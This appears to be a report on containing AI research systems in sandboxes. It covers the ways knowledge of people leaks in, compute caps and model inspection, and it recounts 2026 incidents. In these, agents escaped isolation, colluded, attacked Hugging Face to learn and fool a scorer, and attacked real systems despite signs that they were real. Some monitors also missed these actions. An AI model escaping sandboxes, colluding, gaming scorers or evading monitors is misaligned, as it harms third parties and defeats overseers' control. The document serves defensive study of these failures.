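Language model weights can get into a research environment without anyone deciding to let them in. A colleague might download a model for another project and leave it on a shared disk, or a code editor might come with an AI assistant. Safety monitoring can also bring in a model. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models to watch their agents for misconduct, and a model that can recognise misconduct contains much information about what people object to. If the restricted system can send questions to its monitor, it can use the monitor's model of people. Developers can avoid this by running the monitor on a separate machine that receives the system's logs and sends back only an order to stop.

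Searching for large files would miss some models. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, the size that Oh and Gobet trained in four hours, takes up 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The network that predicted people's moves in rock-paper-scissors had roughly a thousand parameters, which fit in 4 kilobytes. Materials simulations often write files larger than either model.

A safer approach would be to approve outside models one at a time and record a cryptographic hash of each, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. The sandbox could then delete any incoming model whose hash is not on record. This would hardly restrict a materials project, because the weights it needs mostly belong to networks that predict the forces between atoms. It would block the quickest way to get a model of people, but it would not have prevented the coating designer's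 formula, which needed no outside weights.

### Text and records of people

Common scientific software rarely includes a language model, but some of it includes behavioural data. According to its documentation, statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, installs with several such datasets. One records how 210 travellers chose between plane, train, bus and car. Another has 944 people's answers to a survey about the 1996 American election. R, a programming language for statistics, comes with a table of admission decisions on 4,526 applicants to graduate school at Berkeley.

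Other libraries keep such material separate. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a few small datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers, but downloads its collection of about 18,000 posts from internet discussion groups only on request. The language libraries spaCy and NLTK distribute their trained models and text collections separately, and Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads weights when a program first loads them. Cutting off the internet therefore keeps out most of this material, as long as nobody has saved a copy.

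The bundled datasets are too small and too specific for a restricted system to learn much about its supervisors from them. It might mainly learn that people collect records of choices, which it might not otherwise know. Developers can easily delete the datasets.

The project's own records reveal more about people. They include review logs, code comments, bug reports and the history of who changed which file and why. Even chemical data can record human habits. In 2019, Xiwen Jia and colleagues examined published recipes for one class of crystals and found that 17 per cent of the amines, a type of ingredient, appeared in 79 per cent of the compounds. When they ran 548 randomly chosen experiments, the popularity of an amine had no relation to whether the experiment succeeded. A system trained on the published recipes would therefore learn something about chemists' habits as well as chemistry.

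Removing all of this would take a lot of work and deprive the system of some useful technical knowledge. But a system cannot use the laws of physics to calculate what a review panel decided yesterday, so withholding the log strongly protects against the system building a model of that panel.

### Contact with people

People give the system behavioural data whenever they answer it. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, so a panel that reviews 20 designs a week gives the system at most 1,040 bits a year. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. A single 200-word comment could contain as much information as a year of decisions, though most of it would probably be about the design rather than the reviewer.

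Developers could limit reviewers to yes-or-no answers. The system would then have no conversations to learn persuasion from, but reviewers could not explain what was wrong with a design. A few hundred of these answers would still be enough to fit the coating designer's formula. To prevent that, the company would have to hide the answers too and score the designs with an instrument.

An open internet connection also puts a system in contact with people. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking test. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That 8 per cent is a poor estimate for a materials system, because the agents were doing a hacking task with some safety filters turned off. But the test shows that developers who open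 a connection for technical reasons may also give a system people to act on.

### Outside services and lasting storage

One request to an online language model can provide the same knowledge as downloaded weights. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The agent was not restricted to technical work, but a chatbot is the kind of service that would give such a restricted system a model of people.

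Blocking every outside service is inconvenient for programmers, who expect to install software as they need it. Developers can copy an approved set of packages into the sandbox and update it by hand, though this causes some delay. A package service with its own internet connection is easier to run, but it adds a possible way out of the sandbox.

Storage lets a system collect small amounts of information over many tasks. Suppose the coating designer sees 20 decisions a week and loses its files every Friday. If it builds a predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time, a test on 20 decisions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish a good predictor from a lucky one. With 3,000 saved decisions, the standard error is 0.7 points. Wiping the files would also interrupt any plan that runs for months.

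Deleting everything the system has saved would destroy simulation results that took weeks to calculate. A compromise is to keep numerical results in a fixed format and delete notes, programs and logs. Shared caches and archives of past designs need the same treatment, because a system can read them again later.

### Why a cap on computing does little

Suppose a company gives its materials system 64 processors for 30 days, or 46,080 processor-hours. The longest of Oh and Gobet's training runs took 49 hours on one processor, about 0.1 per cent of that budget. A computing cap low enough to prevent that run would also prevent the materials research. Fitting the three weights in the coating designer's formula to 3,000 decisions takes only a few million arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

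A cap on computing power could stop a system from training a language model from scratch. Even a model with half a billion parameters would take about 5,000 hours, or 11 per cent of the budget, which the operators should notice. One with 8 billion would take more than ten times the whole budget. The system would also need an enormous amount of human text, however much computing power it had.

Capping computing power is not enough if developers leave a finished language model on the disk, because another company has already paid for the expensive training. Controlling data and weights is therefore more effective than a cap. The cap is still useful as an alarm, because an unexplained training run is worth investigating even when it is small.

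### A sandbox for a materials system

A specification for the coating company could begin with a form where an engineer enters the working temperature, permitted elements, maximum density and required lifetime. The system returns a composition, processing steps and predicted properties, but no written argument for the design. A technician makes the coating, and the furnace logs how many hours the coating survives.

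The sandbox contains simulation software, approved neural networks for predicting atomic forces, and a database of crystal structures without authors' names, dates or comments. It has no internet connection and no record of the panel's decisions. For costs, the system gets a table of current prices. A long price history would be more useful for planning but would also show how buyers react to shortages.

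Even this arrangement can leak information about the engineers. If the system proposes 100 designs and the engineers choose ten to test, the furnace results reveal which ten they chose. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100, so one batch carries up to 44 bits about the engineers' preferences. The company could prevent this by having a simple program pick the ten at random, but it would then waste furnace time on some designs that an engineer would have rejected at once.

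### A sandbox for machine-learning research

If the system's job is to improve the training of language models, it needs language models to work on, text to train them with and some measure of whether people like the results. Rank and colleagues called for careful sandboxing after some of their agents submitted models they had downloaded or misused a paid service. A sandbox could remove the internet connection and the service, but the base models would remain because they are the subject of the research.

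| | Materials system | Machine-learning research system |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Approved networks for atomic forces | Language models to study and improve |
| Human text and behavioural data | Software manuals and task forms | Large text collections and people's ratings of answers |
| Contact with people | None beyond the forms | New ratings, or a model that imitates the raters |
| Outside services | None | Sources of models and data, or local copies of them |
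| Lasting storage | Numerical results | Code, logs, datasets and saved models |
| Computing power | Large | Large |

One way to narrow the second column is to prevent the system from reading the training text. The system would write training programs, and a separate machine would run them on the text, keep the trained model and return only a score. A four-digit score carries about 13 bits, so a thousand runs would return less than 2 kilobytes, and the system would learn little about people from the text. But it would do worse research because it could not see what went wrong, much as Lee and colleagues' agent wrote worse scaffolds without the full logs.

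Developers could also limit the system to models of proteins or crystals. Some of its discoveries, such as faster training methods, might work for language models too, but the system could not directly study how to make a language model polite, persuasive or honest. Developers who want a system to do that work can't rely mainly on its ignorance of people.

### What happened when isolation failed

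Both specifications assume that the sandbox works. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents could install software through an internal package service, which had its own internet connection. The agents used this service as shared storage and as a way out of the sandbox.

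Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

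This resembles the coating designer's interest in its panel, except that a program replaces the reviewers. The agents had read a published description of the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so much of their effort was pointless. Skilled agents can therefore work for days from a wrong idea of how they will be evaluated.

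The set-up was partly at fault. OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The tests included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. A team had also seen signs of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the July response did not know how serious they were.

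OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Their conduct was a separate problem. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, though OpenAI describes a few that refused. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published the next day under the same title, notes that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

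In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents with a simpler technical cause. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so they did not have to break out. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

But the wrong setting does not explain why the models attacked real systems. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same episode. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent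 of the time.

For a restricted system, a wrong setting is more worrying than a security flaw because using an open connection takes little skill. A materials system might be poor at finding security flaws and still be able to call an online language model. A restricted coding system could plausibly find flaws too, since that is technical work. But agents in hacking tests are unusually likely to look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. None of these agents lacked knowledge of people, and the investigations do not describe any of them as looking for a model of people.

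Fixing the sandboxes took time and people. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of them by October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access, because a false statement can make the model doubt that anything it finds is real.

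### Can developers cut a useful system off from people?

The argument for containment is that detailed knowledge of people has to come from people. A system can be excellent at chemistry and still have no way to work out how a particular committee votes. If developers control every source of data and weights, the system can't obtain the missing facts by becoming more technically skilled. If the restriction hardly affects the system's work, even a company that cares little about safety might accept it.

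The opposing argument is that a system has to exchange information with people to be useful to them. Their requests alone reveal something about what they want, and medicine requires far more information about people. A system that designs drugs has to consider which side effects patients will tolerate and whether they will remember to take a pill three times a day. Trial records also show who dropped out and why. Withholding all this would make the product worse and would not restrain a competitor's system.

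The two arguments hold for different jobs. Containment looks practical when people can state the task on a fixed form and score the result with an instrument, as with the coatings. An AI could learn something about people from a few hundred forms, but probably far too little to predict how a safety team would respond to a lie. Containment is harder for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit network, because designing it well requires passenger records, which are behavioural data.

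A sandbox might also have to keep out more as systems improve, because a much more capable system might infer more about people from the same forms and furnace results. No experiment has measured how much more. Developers could test this by giving successive systems the same restricted data and asking each to predict decisions it has never seen.

### Checking what the system makes

A restricted system that trains models will produce weights that are not on any approved list. It has to run each new model to find out whether it works, so requiring an inspection before the first run would stop most research. It is more practical to let new models run inside the sandbox and inspect them before they affect which designs people see, another task uses them, or the company releases them.

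An inspector can start by retraining the model from the recorded program and approved data. If the copy makes clearly different predictions, the original may have used something missing from the record, though random variation in training can also cause differences. This check roughly doubles the computing needed for each model the company wants to keep.

The inspector next checks whether the model predicts people's decisions. Suppose the coating designer submits a network meant to predict cracking. The inspector takes 200 pairs of coatings with the same furnace results, where the panel accepted one coating and rejected the other. A network that has learned only to predict cracking should rate the accepted coating as better in about half the pairs. If it does so in 70 per cent, the result is almost six standard errors above chance. The network may have learned the panel's habits, or the panel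 may have noticed a real weakness that the furnace tests missed. More physical tests could separate these explanations.

A model that passes could still be close to learning to predict people. Marosi and Antal's chess models sometimes failed completely at a withheld skill but learned it from little data. An inspector could therefore train a copy of the submitted model and a new network on some of the panel's decisions. If the copy learns much faster, the submitted model already contains something useful for predicting people. This test creates models of people, so the inspector should run it outside the system's reach and delete those models afterward.

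Datasets need inspection as well. A column named "stability" might contain the panel's decisions. The inspector can require that every column come from an instrument or a program, and can recalculate a sample of the values. But some information is hard to find even in data that looks correct. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also began to favour owls. The effect appeared when both models were built from the same starting model, but generally not when their starting models differed. The experiment passed on a preference, not knowledge of people, but it is a good reason to record which model produced a dataset and to be careful about training a closely related model on it.

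Inspection can also fail because there is too much to inspect. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one set of test runs. Its second covered about 481 million, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for another AI model to review. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An inspector should therefore test a model's behaviour separately from any explanation the model gives.

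False alarms create more work. Suppose a system makes 10,000 models a year, ten of which predict people. A test that catches 90 per cent of those ten but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones will raise about 209 alarms, of which nine are correct. Reviewers who see 22 false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously. When Anthropic checked its training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false.

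The materials company can reduce this problem by keeping only a few predictors per project and inspecting each thoroughly. A machine-learning research system produces far more. GPT-5.5 made 522 training attempts in the runs that Gao and colleagues analysed. If each took an hour to inspect, one inspector would need 13 working weeks to check them all.
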